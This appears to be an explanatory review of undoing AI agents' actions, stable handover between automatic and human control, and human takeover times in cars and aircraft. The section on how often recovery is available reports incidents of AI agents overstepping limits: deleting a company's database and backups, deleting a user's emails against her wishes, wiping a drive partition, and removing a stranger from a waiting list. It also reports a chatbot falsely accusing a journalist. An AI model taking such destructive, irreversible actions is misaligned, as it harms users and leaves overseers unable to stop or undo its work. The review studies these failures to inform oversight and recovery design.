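Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, apply these ideas to the tools that AI agents use. They set three requirements for exact restoration:

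- A complete record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- Whoever wants to restore that state already has the authority to write it back, without needing another person.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log may provide a record of the earlier state, s, without giving anyone the authority to restore it or keeping outsiders away. These three requirements fit the formal definition of reversibility well. Without a record, nobody knows what s was, and without authority, nobody is able to return the system to it. If an outsider has learned something in the meantime, s cannot be fully restored, because nobody can remove that knowledge.

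Waghmare and Sufi then sort tools into five classes.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing to recover | Act | 333 |
| R1, restorable | A recorded earlier state that the agent can write back and no outsider has seen changed | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at limited cost, to an acceptable equivalent | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 |
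| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | No recall or compensation possible | Never act without explicit authorisation | 115 |

The 536 tools come from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to other software. Most of the tools have no effect to undo. Of the 203 that do, 115 (57%) are classed as irreversible and only 31 as restorable. The scheme leans towards caution, because it classes each tool by its most serious effect and counts unrecognised tools as irreversible. The counts also rest on draft judgments about what the tools can do, and they do not measure how often agents do irreversible things.

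Tools that use the protocol can already carry labels such as "read-only" or "destructive". When Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their classes for 481 tools, they got a different class for 118. The labels cannot express compensation, so the translation never produces R2.

A copy made in advance can move an action into a safer class. In recordings of AI agents at work, Waghmare and Sufi found 59 cases in which an agent added text to a file. Fifteen of these met their conditions for a private copy, and all 15 files were restored exactly in a simulation.

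### A restored file and a colleague's edits

Suppose an agent wrongly changes the first paragraph of a report at 9:05 and a colleague corrects the third paragraph at 9:20. At 9:30, someone who has a complete copy of the report from 9:00 discovers the agent's mistake. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways to undo the mistake in a situation like this.

- Put the 9:00 copy back. This removes the agent's mistake and the colleague's correction along with it.
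- Put the copy back only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did. The colleague has, so the software leaves the file alone and the mistake stays.
- Compare the 9:00, 9:05 and 9:30 versions. The difference between the first two is what the agent changed, and the software reverses only that. The colleague's correction stays.

Each method gave the same result in all four test files. When the later edit was on the same line as the agent's, the comparison method also left the file unchanged, and a person would have had to resolve the conflict.

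Once other people have edited the file, they want it as it would now be if the agent had never touched it. Putting the old copy back fully satisfies the formal definition, because the file is in state s again, but it discards their later edits. Comparing versions can produce the file they want when the edits are independent of each other, but not when a colleague rewrote the third paragraph because of what the agent had put in the first. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat protecting later work as a separate condition, which their requirements for exact restoration do not cover.

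### Undo commands that depend on the circumstances

Undoing an agent's work can fail even in Git, a program that records successive versions of files. An agent saves a version by making a commit, and a command called a soft reset undoes the latest commit. This worked in ordinary cases. When the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, however, the reset restored the files but not the markers of a merge in progress. When a contributor had made a commit after the agent's, the reset undid the contributor's commit instead of the agent's.

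*Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021), a work on automated planning, defines an action as uniformly reversible if a single sequence of steps undoes it whatever the starting state. The soft reset does not make a Git commit uniformly reversible, because the user must first check for a pending merge and for later commits.

The database program SQLite produced similar exceptions. Deleting a table that an agent had created restored the database, except that a table with automatically numbered rows left an empty internal table behind. If someone had added a row in the meantime, the deletion destroyed that row, although the database then looked exactly as it had at the start. Changes to existing data were already committed when the agent's tool reported back, so the database's rollback command could not undo them. Waghmare and Sufi could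 still restore an old value if they had a copy of it and nobody had changed the same row since.

They also closed browser tabs containing unsaved text. Reopening the tab recovered text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three recovered text from a richer editor. The correct class for a "close tab" tool therefore depends on the browser and the type of text field.

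These tests are small and use artificial data, with 48 observations on files and 32 on Git and SQLite, all without simultaneous edits. One counterexample refutes the claim that an undo command always works, but tests chosen to probe particular commands cannot show how often such commands fail.

The class ratings have weaker support. Only one person, Sufi, checked them, rating 148 of 150 tools and leaving two undecided. For 139 of the 148, an AI proposed the ratings and Sufi approved them in batches. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft, while 67 were stricter and six more lenient. Agreement was lowest for the restorable class, where Sufi kept one of the 31 tools and moved the other 30 to stricter classes. Waghmare and Sufi attribute some of the differences to assumptions about who might observe a change and who can restore the earlier state. Those assumptions vary between workplaces,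 so an organisation would have to rate its tools again under its own conditions before letting an agent act on the ratings.

### How often recovery is available

Research on AI agents has paid little attention to how their actions can be undone. Ding and colleagues sorted 435 works on persistent agents by the operations they cover. They found that 269 cover retrieving stored information, while 27 cover some form of rollback. Rollback here includes reverting the agent's own stored facts, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues consider it almost certain that fewer than 27 works cover undoing outside effects.

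Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, found a similar imbalance in 63 research papers, manuals and other public documents about agents. Monitoring records were clearly visible in 37 of them, and a means of recovery was clearly visible in only two. The low count for recovery is more striking because they chose documents rich in technical detail, although developers may have recovery tools that they do not describe in public.

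Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, classified 695 publicly reported incidents involving systems from chatbots to coding agents. An incident could fall into several categories. In 60 incidents, people could see a failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect. In 42, trying to stop the system or hand the task to a person did not restore human control. There were also 42 in which the people affected could not undo the result or have it put right.

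A coding agent deleted the main database and its backups at a company called PocketOS in about nine seconds. A director at Meta watched an agent delete her emails and could not stop it from her phone. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, it had permanently deleted more than 200. Another agent, while exploring what it could do in a booking system, removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore the person's place.

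Of the 60 failures that nobody had time to stop, 54 involved systems that worked largely by themselves. Of the 42 cases where repair failed, 20 involved systems with high autonomy and 22 involved systems with low autonomy. At low autonomy, the problem was usually a statement that the system kept producing. For example, Microsoft's Copilot falsely described a German journalist as having committed crimes he had reported on, and the claim reappeared three days after it was removed. These counts do not measure how often recovery fails, because they come from public reports, which may overrepresent severe outcomes and rarely include mistakes that an organisation caught and quietly undid.

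Wang and colleagues argue that an undo function must be in place before a system acts, because undoing an action requires something that the action left intact. Google's coding agent Antigravity was clearing one project's temporary files when it deleted a user's entire drive partition. Its command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. To keep the files recoverable, someone would have had to block that command or copy the drive before the agent started.

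## When can control pass to a person without causing instability?

Suppose the automatic controller is keeping the tank at its set point of 60 °C by holding the steam valve 60% open, while the manual control is still at 20%, where it was last left. If the operator switches to manual, the valve closes to 20% at once. If liquid flows in at 20 °C and the heating is proportional to the valve opening, the tank then cools towards 33 °C, losing 2.5 °C in the first minute. The changeover alone causes this disturbance, as the process and the controller are both working properly.

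### Bumpless transfer

Engineers prevent such jumps with bumpless transfer, which means changing between manual and automatic control without disturbing the process. Changing to manual is easier than changing to automatic. While the controller is working, the manual control copies the controller's output, so it is already at 60% when the operator turns the switch.

The change back to automatic is harder because the controller has a memory. A common type of industrial controller calculates

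valve opening = Kc × ε + b

where ε is the deviation from the set point, Kc is the strength of the response, and b is a running total of past deviations. The running total lets the controller remove the constant offset that a purely proportional controller can leave.

Suppose Kc is 5 percentage points per degree, and b was 60 when the operator took over. The inflow has since turned cold, and for fifteen minutes the operator has held the valve at 75% while the tank stayed 2 °C below its set point. If b has not changed, the controller will set the valve to 70% when it takes over, a drop of 5 points. If b has kept growing by one point per degree per minute, it has reached 90, and the controller will open the valve to 100%.

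The remedy is to make the idle controller's memory follow the actual valve position. McMillan (2015), in *What Is the Definition of PID Bumpless Transfer?*, gives the formula b = m − Kc × ε, where m is the manual valve opening. Here b becomes 75 − 10 = 65, so the controller's first output is 75% and the valve does not move. *04.03 PID Control with Bumpless Transfer*, a set of university course notes, describes a controller with an extra "tracking" input for this purpose. MathWorks software has a tracking mode that keeps adjusting the running total while the process is under manual control.

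Yamé and Kinnaert's *On Bumps and Reduction of Switching Transients in Multicontroller Systems* (2007) traces the disturbance to a mismatch between the idle controller's memory and the recent history of the process. Without this mismatch, the process behaves as though the new controller had been controlling it all along, even if the valve jumps at the changeover. The paper proposes a single memory that all the controllers share and that always receives the actual input to the process, so that any controller can take over from any other.

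Bumpless transfer also does not determine which temperature the controller should aim for. In McMillan's article, an engineer reports that 99% of the usage in his company's plants is based on the set point moving to the current temperature at the changeover. The controller would then hold the tank at 58 °C until someone noticed. In the rarer usage, the set point stays at 60 °C, and the controller starts from 75% and gradually opens the valve further. McMillan considers a smooth start essential in every case but treats the moving set point as optional, depending on the process and its operators.

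The operator also relies on memory, which a tracking input cannot update. An operator who takes over a valve at 60% without knowing that the inflow has just turned cold is in much the same position as a controller with an outdated b.

### Switching between two stable controllers

Frequent changeovers can make a process unstable even if each one is smooth and each controller is stable by itself. This can happen, for example, when the automatic controller reacts strongly and the operator gently.

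- Under the controller, a tank that is 1 °C too cold reaches the right temperature a quarter of a swing later, but with the valve 3 points too far open. In the next quarter, those 3 points would make the tank slightly less than 1 °C too hot, so the swings die away.
- Under the operator, a valve that is 3 points too far open makes the tank nearly 3 °C too hot a quarter of a swing later. In the next quarter, the valve would end up slightly less than 3 points too far closed, so these swings die away too.

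If the two swap places every quarter of a swing, 1 °C becomes 3 points, 3 points become nearly 3 °C, and 3 °C become nearly 9 points.

Hespanha and Morse (1999) proved in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* that switching among stable linear systems does not cause instability if it is slow enough on average. Their argument gives each controller its own measure, V, of how far the process is from its normal state.

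1. While a controller is in charge, its V shrinks at a rate of at least λ, so after t seconds no more than e^(−λt) of it remains.
2. At a switch, the new controller's V may be up to μ times as large as the old one's for the same state of the process.
3. After T seconds and N switches, V is therefore at most μ^N × e^(−λT) times its starting value.
4. If the mean time between switches is τa, then N is about T/τa, and this limit shrinks towards zero as long as τa > ln(μ)/λ.

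With μ = 4 and λ = 0.5 per second, the mean time between switches must exceed ln(4)/0.5, or about 2.8 seconds. With each switch, the limit on V grows by 47% if control changes hands every two seconds (4e^(−1) = 1.47) and falls by almost half if it changes hands every four seconds (4e^(−2) = 0.54). Some works, such as *Stabilizing switching signals for switched linear systems* (2013), write the threshold as ln(μ)/(2λ0), where λ0 is the rate at which the deviation itself shrinks. V shrinks twice as fast because it depends on the square of the deviation.

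The rule applies to an average, so it permits an occasional burst of switches. This suits emergencies, in which an operator may take over, hand back control too early and have to take over again. However, three extra switches can multiply V by up to 64, which adds up to 8.3 seconds to the settling time, and the batch may be ruined before the system settles.

An engineer also cannot assume that a waiting time between switches is safe as an average because it is safe as a minimum. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) gives a counterexample in which a waiting time guarantees stability if every interval is at least that long, but not if only the average interval is.

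A process that fails the condition may still be stable, because real switches may be much less harmful than the worst case. If one measure V works for both controllers, then μ = 1, its logarithm is zero, and control can pass between them any number of times, however quickly, without causing instability. Zhai and colleagues (2006), in the journal *Nonlinear Analysis*, proved that such a shared measure exists for a class called normal systems when all the parts are stable.

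The simplest way to limit switching is to make each controller stay in charge for a minimum time, but Hespanha and Morse point out that a nonlinear process may go out of control before that time is up. They instead use hysteresis, in which the supervisor, the program that selects the controller, keeps a running measure of each candidate's error and switches only when the current controller's error exceeds the best candidate's by a fixed proportion, such as 20%.

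A person who sees a fault should be able to take over immediately, without waiting to satisfy either rule. It seems sensible to delay the return to automatic control instead, since the average counts switches in both directions.

### When one of the controllers is unstable

Sometimes one of the two controllers cannot steady the process, for example because the automatic controller has a faulty sensor or the operator is a novice who reacts too late. Switching slowly is then not enough, because the process could spend most of its time under that controller. In *Stability analysis of switched systems with stable and unstable subsystems*, Zhai, Hu and colleagues (2000) found that the process is still stable if the average time between switches is long enough and the total time under unstable control is relatively short. *Stabilizing switching signals* (2017) explains that the average time between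 switches limits the number of switches, and that a separate condition has to limit the time under unstable control.

Suppose V shrinks at rate λs under the stable controller and grows at rate λu under the unstable one. Over a long period with N switches, Ts seconds of stable control and Tu seconds of unstable control, V shrinks overall if

N × ln(μ) + λu × Tu < λs × Ts

Suppose μ is again 4, with λs = 0.5 and λu = 1 per second, and a trainee takes over for two seconds at a time. Each turn involves two switches, which add 2.77 to the left side, and the two seconds of unstable control add another 2. The stable controller must then run for at least 9.5 seconds between turns. If switching had no destabilizing effect, four seconds would be enough.

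This condition concerns the long run, so a single long turn in the unstable mode could still be disastrous. At a growth rate of 1 per second, V increases about 22,000-fold in ten seconds. Agarwal (2017), in *A Simple Loop Dwell Time Approach for Stability of Switched Systems*, therefore sets both a minimum time in the stable mode and a maximum time in the unstable one, called the flee time. For systems that move around a loop of several stable modes, Agarwal shows that a minimum total time for the whole loop can be enough, without a minimum for each mode. For example, a plant that goes from automatic to manual control, then through a test mode and back to automatic, could keep the test short if it stayed longer in another mode.

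### The limit set by human delay

A person who takes control introduces two kinds of delay. The first is takeover time, which experimenters have measured in drivers and pilots and which occurs once, before the person's first input. The second recurs with every later correction, because the person needs time to notice a change, decide what to do and move the control.

The later delay sets a strict limit if the process is unstable by itself. Suppose a deviation y grows at rate a when nobody corrects it, and the person applies a correction of strength k, in proportion to the deviation τ seconds ago:

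rate of change of y = a × y(t) − k × y(t − τ)

1. Without delay, the correction works if k is greater than a.
2. As the delay increases, the process reaches a point where y swings steadily, neither growing nor shrinking. Putting a swing of frequency ω into the equation gives cos(ωτ) = a/k and ω = √(k² − a²).
3. If θ stands for ωτ, an angle between 0 and π/2 radians, then ω = a × tan(θ), and the delay at this point is θ/(a × tan θ).
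4. Since tan(θ) is always greater than θ in this range, that delay is always less than 1/a.

Proportional correction can therefore work only if a × τ is less than 1. *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (2025) proves the same limit, which holds however strong the correction is.

When a process has a = 0.5 per second, an uncorrected deviation doubles every 1.4 seconds. The limit on the delay is two seconds, but the person's task becomes difficult at delays well below that.

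| Delay in each correction | a × τ | Strengths k that work (per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0.25 | 0.5 to 2.8 |
| 1 second | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.27 |
| 1.5 seconds | 0.75 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 2 seconds | 1 | None |

At a delay of 1.5 seconds, the deviation keeps growing if a person corrects it a little too weakly, and swings back and forth by increasing amounts if they correct it a little too strongly. Once the delay reaches two seconds, correcting more strongly does not help. A person who anticipates the process may do better than the formula allows, because the formula assumes they respond only to the deviation they have already seen.

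The heated tank has no such limit. With the valve in a fixed position, its temperature settles by itself, so a slow operator can always leave the valve alone. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (2018) makes the general point that the longest tolerable delay is infinite for a process that is already stable, because a controller that does nothing keeps it stable. A slow operator who reacts too strongly can still make the temperature swing. But doing nothing is not safe for the tank from MIT OpenCourseWare, whose chemical reaction gives off heat.

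People's delays also vary from one moment to the next. Pang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Wireless Human-Machine Collaboration in Industry 5.0*, analysed a process that a person and a machine control together over wireless links, with a random lag in the person's commands. If the person works alone, the process is stable when

(average of α^L) × αH < 1

Here α is the factor by which the disturbance can grow in each step without a command, L is the number of steps between commands, and αH is the factor by which the disturbance changes in the step when a command arrives. If α is 1.1 and a command arrives every ten steps, each command must reduce the disturbance to below 39% of its size. If the gap is equally likely to be two steps or eighteen, the mean is still ten, but each command must reduce the disturbance to below 30%. An operator's average delay is therefore a poor guide to safety,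 because a long gap adds more growth than a short gap avoids.

The result is very different if the machine stays in control between the person's commands. Suppose it reduces the disturbance by 10% in every step and the wireless links are reliable. After ten steps 35% is left, so a clumsy command could nearly treble what remains without making the process unstable. Pang and colleagues also tested the theory with a person and a machine jointly controlling a pole balanced on a moving cart.

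### Delay and switching together

Delay and switching each reduce the margin that keeps a process stable, so a system that tolerates either one may not tolerate both. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, analyse control loops in which an AI agent can adjust a controller, replace it with another, consult outside tools or change the goal. With a total delay of τ, the condition on the mean time between switches becomes

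τa > ln(μ)/(λ − β × τ)

where β measures how sensitive the process is to delay. In their simulated example, μ is 2.2, λ is 0.609 per second and β is 2.5. Without delay, the switches must be 1.3 seconds apart on average. A delay of 0.1 seconds raises this to 2.2 seconds, and 0.2 seconds raises it to 7.2. At about 0.24 seconds the margin is gone, and the formula no longer guarantees stability at any rate of switching.

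Eslami and Yu describe λ as a "stability budget", which delay, switching and the agent's adjustments all use up. They give two examples.

| | Slow agent | Fast agent |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 0.609 | 0.609 |
| Used by adjusting the controller | 0.120 | 2.800 |
| Used by delay | 0.075 (0.03 seconds) | 0.500 (0.2 seconds) |
| Used by switching | 0.197 (every 4 seconds) | 1.971 (every 0.4 seconds) |
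| Remaining | 0.217 | −4.662 |

The process settled in the first simulation and ran out of control in the second. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of delay, because the fast agent's adjustments alone used more than four times the budget. A series of simulations with different delays and switching times is better evidence. Two controllers that were each stable on their own became unstable together when they alternated faster than about once every 1.2 to 1.35 seconds, and the minimum interval needed for stability increased steadily with the delay.

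These are small simulated systems without human participants, and Eslami and Yu acknowledge that their condition is cautious and that its constants may be hard to determine for an agent built on a language model. If the balance is negative, the guarantee is lost, but the process does not necessarily fail. The budget is still useful for thinking about approval. The total delay includes the time the agent takes to decide on a switch, so requiring a person to approve each switch would add to the delay, but it might also make switches rarer. Whether approval makes the process more or less stable depends on which effect is larger.

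The budget is also hard to manage if different people or programs control different parts of it. One team might shorten the interval between switches while another adds a slow tool, and neither would see that the combination is unsafe. Eslami and Yu suggest a shared budget or a supervisor that oversees all the parts.

They also show that hysteresis can guarantee a minimum time between switches. Suppose the agent changes to one controller when a score rises to h and to the other when it falls to −h. If the score can change by at most M per second, at least 2h/M seconds must pass between switches. With h = 1 and M = 0.5, the minimum is four seconds, which would satisfy the earlier requirement of 2.8 seconds.

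### Testing whether the process is in a suitable state

Even when the frequency of transfers is limited, each one must still happen at a suitable moment. Kalabić and Di Cairano (2019), in *Smooth Transitions in Shared Control Using Constraint-Admissible Sets*, test the state of a car before changing who steers it. They choose limits on its position, sideways speed and steering, then calculate the set of all states from which the automatic steering would keep the car within those limits at every later moment. They do this calculation in advance, so in traffic the computer only has to check whether the car's present state is in the set.

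The driver turns automatic steering on and off without a button. It begins when the driver brings the car into the set for the stricter limits, which include staying within 0.5 metres of the lane's centre and drifting sideways at no more than 0.5 metres per second. The steering wheel works throughout, and when the car leaves the set for the looser limits of 1 metre and 1 metre per second, it treats the driver as having taken over. The gap between the two sets should also prevent rapid switching back and forth, much as hysteresis does.

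A simpler test would check only whether the car is within the limits now. A car that is 0.4 metres from the centre and drifting outwards at 0.4 metres per second would pass, although it will cross the 0.5-metre line in a quarter of a second unless the drift slows. In a driving simulator at 80 km/h, the force on the steering wheel when automatic steering began was typically about twice as large with the simpler test, and the changeover felt jerky.

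The set also helped the system to distinguish a takeover from a request to change lanes. Kalabić and Di Cairano's system can change lanes automatically when the driver starts to steer towards another lane. When they removed the set from that decision, the system misclassified a large, rapid turn of the wheel as a request to change lanes. With the set in place, it correctly classified a smaller turn of similar speed as a takeover.

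These demonstrations were done in a simulator, and the sets describe what the automatic steering can do, not the driver's abilities. Control passes to the driver when the automatic steering can no longer guarantee that the car will stay within the limits. That is reasonable if the driver caused the departure on purpose, but if a gust of wind caused it, the driver takes over a car in a difficult state, perhaps without warning.

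A test for the person would need its own set. Suppose again that a deviation grows at 0.5 per second and that the operator's strongest correction can reduce it by 4 units per second. The operator can recover only from deviations below 8, because larger ones grow faster than the operator can correct them. If the first correction comes two seconds after the request, the deviation grows by a factor of 2.7 before then, so it must be below 2.9 at the time of the request. The operator's recovery deadline is the last moment at which the deviation is still below this limit for an operator acting alone.

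### Sharing control between pilot and autopilot

Aircraft autopilots often disengage when they can no longer cope, which may give the pilot control at the worst time. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, tested two alternatives. Both depend on "capacity for maneuver", which is how far the actuators that move the aircraft's control surfaces are from their limits.

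In one arrangement, the autopilot still hands over completely, but an alarm signals the pilot to take over when this capacity starts to change unusually fast. Fifteen people, one of them an airline pilot, used a joystick to keep a simulated aircraft on a moving target. At 50 seconds, the aircraft's response changed severely. The alarm sounded either immediately, 1.1 seconds later (when the capacity measure triggered it), or 5.5 seconds later.

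| Who controlled the aircraft | Tracking error | Increase in error around the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot throughout | 478 | Not reported |
| Person, immediate alarm | 354 | 82 |
| Person, alarm at 1.1 seconds | 348 | 26 |
| Person, alarm at 5.5 seconds | 383 | 216 |

People did better than the autopilot even after a late alarm. Tracking error did not differ significantly between the immediate alarm and the one at 1.1 seconds. Eraslan and colleagues use the last column to measure how bumpy the transfer was, and the alarm at 1.1 seconds was clearly best by that measure. But the measure compares the ten seconds before the fault with the ten seconds after it. With the late alarm, people took control an average of 6.6 seconds after the fault, so much of the increase reflects an autopilot that was already failing rather than a jolt at the transfer.

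The evidence from a milder fault is weaker, because only three people took part and the increases in error were almost the same for all three alarms, at 196 to 209. People again followed the target better than the autopilot did, with errors of 217 to 259, compared with 408 for the autopilot.

In the other arrangement, pilot and autopilot share control. The autopilot flies a simulated F-16 throughout, and after a fault the pilot sets a number from 1 to 20 to adjust how cautiously the autopilot uses the actuators. Eraslan and colleagues also call this number μ, but it is unrelated to the μ in the switching rule. Suppose an actuator's limit is 100, the last quarter of its range is a reserve, and the autopilot would otherwise command 95. With the number set to n, the command becomes (95 + 75n)/(1 + n), which is 85 if n is 1 and 79 if n is 4. The autopilot also relaxes the path it follows so that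 it does not keep commanding more than the damaged aircraft can do. A higher setting therefore gives up some accuracy to keep more capacity for the next fault.

The faults left the actuators with 15% to 30% of their normal effectiveness. Eraslan and colleagues report that interaction based on capacity for maneuver reduced tracking errors and left more capacity overall. They did not compare sharing control with switching it, so their experiments do not establish that sharing is better.

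There is nevertheless a good theoretical reason for the pilot and autopilot to share control. The autopilot continues to make the fast corrections, as in Pang and colleagues' combined system, so the pilot's delay affects only an occasional adjustment. Sharing also avoids a change of controller, which could itself destabilize the aircraft. However, deviations are guaranteed to stay bounded from any starting condition only if the aircraft is stable by itself. For an unstable aircraft, the guarantee covers a restricted range of starting conditions.

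Sharing control also requires a working autopilot. If its sensors give false readings, a more cautious setting will not correct them, and the pilot has to fly by hand. In the joystick experiments, people who had trained for the alarm and were waiting for it needed about a second just to press the button.

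## How quickly and how well do people take over?

The people in the joystick experiments knew an alarm was coming. But a driver may be reading when the car signals for help, and a plant operator may have been looking at a steady display for hours. People in this position tend to respond later and control the process less well than people who have been controlling it all along. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

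### Why monitoring is a poor preparation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of the problem and concerns process plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the automation and take over if it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes both watching and taking over harder.

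Monitoring an automated system is difficult because people's attention fades. Vigilance experiments found that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for a rare event for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm can detect the event instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

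Taking over is difficult because it requires knowledge that builds up slowly. People who run a process by hand remember their own predictions and decisions about it as well as the latest readings. Bainbridge reports that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly takes over from automation has had no such preparation.

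Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose scale builds up inside the tank's heating pipes, so that the same valve opening delivers less heat. The controller opens the valve further and the temperature stays at 60 °C. Nothing looks wrong until the valve is fully open and the temperature starts to fall. The operator then takes over a tank with no heating power in reserve. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to monitor the variables they control for unusual movements, and to fail obviously.

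Bainbridge's most far-reaching argument is about checking the automation's decisions. A plant installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so an operator can't verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable. But if the plant chose the computer because human judgement was inadequate, the operator has little reason to trust their own answer when the two disagree. Bainbridge called monitoring under these conditions "an impossible task". The argument is strongest for decisions that depend on fast or complex calculation, and weaker when an operator can see an error directly, such as a reading of 55 °C for a tank that is visibly boiling.

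People may also be confused about what the automation is doing, or whether it is on. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) notes that braking commonly switches off a car's automatic speed control, whereas pressing the accelerator may switch it off or only override it, depending on the car. A driver used to one arrangement could easily misjudge the other, and wait for the car to brake when it no longer will.

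How quickly and how well drivers take over seem to depend on different things. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025), 57 people took over a simulated car in nine situations. Drivers who were more aware of their surroundings responded sooner. How well they then drove depended more on their spare capacity, which is their ability to handle the task minus what the task demands. The evidence is correlational and relies partly on ratings that drivers gave after each takeover, when they already knew how it had gone.

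### How long drivers take

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on how drivers resume control. They measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually identify as turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel. Putting a hand on the wheel does not count, because drivers do that largely by reflex and the time it takes varies little between situations.

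The review cites an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds and a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Both figures come from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which collected 520 average times from 129 studies. Because the range covers group averages, individual drivers vary more widely. Much of the range reflects differences in the situations drivers faced. In one study near the bottom of the range, people braked for a conspicuous red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average. In the study at the top, they had a 60-second countdown and no need to hurry.

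Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same studies.

| Comparison | Difference in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Request by sound instead of by a visual signal alone | 1.41 seconds faster |

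The figures for closed eyes and for sound each rest on five or fewer studies. Age made no consistent difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because takeover time depends on motivation as well as ability. Drivers with time to spare, for example, check their mirrors or adjust their seat before taking over.

The overall average may be unreliable because practice affects takeover times. In most of the studies, each person took over several times, whereas car owners might get their first urgent request after months of uneventful driving. On the other hand, nearly all the studies used simulators, where drivers may feel less need to hurry. The 2026 review also cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, which took only 1.14 seconds on average.

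Averages also don't show how long the slowest drivers take. Most drivers' takeover times are typically fairly close together, but a few are much longer. For example, older drivers who were reading when the request came took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal curve, a common shape for response times, about one in twelve would need more than seven seconds and about one in eighty more than ten. Some of these slow drivers would presumably have hurried if the situation had been urgent. But the published averages also leave out drivers who never responded, so they understate how long people take.

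The slowest responses matter most when the process gets worse while nobody controls it. If a deviation grows at 0.5 per second, as in the earlier example of an unstable process, someone who responds four seconds later than average faces a deviation more than seven times as large. Zhang and colleagues warn that their averages cannot establish a safe time budget, since accidents may come from extreme cases such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

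### How much time to give them

A driver also needs time after the first input to steer or brake. Liang and colleagues therefore divide the time budget into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

Researchers have most often tested a time budget of seven seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h covers 194 metres. A driver who takes the average 2.72 seconds to respond travels 76 metres before doing so, and then has 4.28 seconds left to avoid the obstacle.

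Drivers who have too little time to take over respond quickly but badly. In a 2013 experiment that the review cites, drivers took over after 2.10 seconds when they had five seconds and after 2.89 seconds when they had seven. Drivers under time pressure tend to brake or steer too hard, and in the worst case they crash, so Zhang and colleagues regard a short takeover time as a possible sign of danger.

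If the time budget is too long, the driver may see no reason for the request and dismiss it as a false alarm, or carry on with another task. Liang and colleagues therefore propose an inverted U, in which results improve as the budget grows beyond the takeover time, reach a peak, and then decline gradually.

The evidence for a decline at long time budgets is weaker than the evidence against short ones. Liang and colleagues present the curve as a hypothesis, and their measure of results combines safety with comfort and efficiency. They expect safety to remain high after the peak while the driver's experience gets worse. People also disagree about what is too long. In one study, older participants preferred 45 seconds to 15, while another study tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and judged 10 seconds acceptable.

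How much time drivers should get to take over also depends on the driver and the traffic. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), 57 drivers in a simulator were asked to take over seven seconds before their car would have hit an obstacle. Nobody crashed, but drivers generally wanted more time. In denser traffic they braked harder, came closer to a collision and felt less safe. The drivers who did best had five or six seconds left after their first input.

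The 2025 experiment led to a proposal for an adaptive time budget. The car would predict the driver's takeover time and add 6.35 seconds if the prediction was three seconds or less, or 5.30 seconds if it was longer. An alert driver who needed two seconds would get 8.35 seconds, and a distracted one who needed five would get 10.30.

Giving slower drivers more time is sensible, but the experiment provides limited support for these particular numbers. Every driver had seven seconds, so only those who responded within one or two had five or six left. They may have done well because they were alert or the situation was easy, not because of the buffer. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the budget independently of the driver's speed. No participant drove with an adaptive budget, and a car that used one would have to predict the takeover time before making the request.

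### The safety margin on real roads

Simulator studies usually measure takeover time from a request to take over. Many takeovers on real roads happen without a request because the driver decides to intervene. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 video clips of takeovers by 364 drivers, along with data from the cars, which could steer and control their own speed but needed the driver's constant supervision. Each clip runs from ten seconds before the automation disengaged to ten seconds after.

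Many drivers took over only to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light. Wang and Zhou excluded those clips and analysed 6,206 takeovers in which the car stayed in its lane or followed another vehicle. In 65.6% of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they started before the automation disengaged, typically by a fraction of a second.

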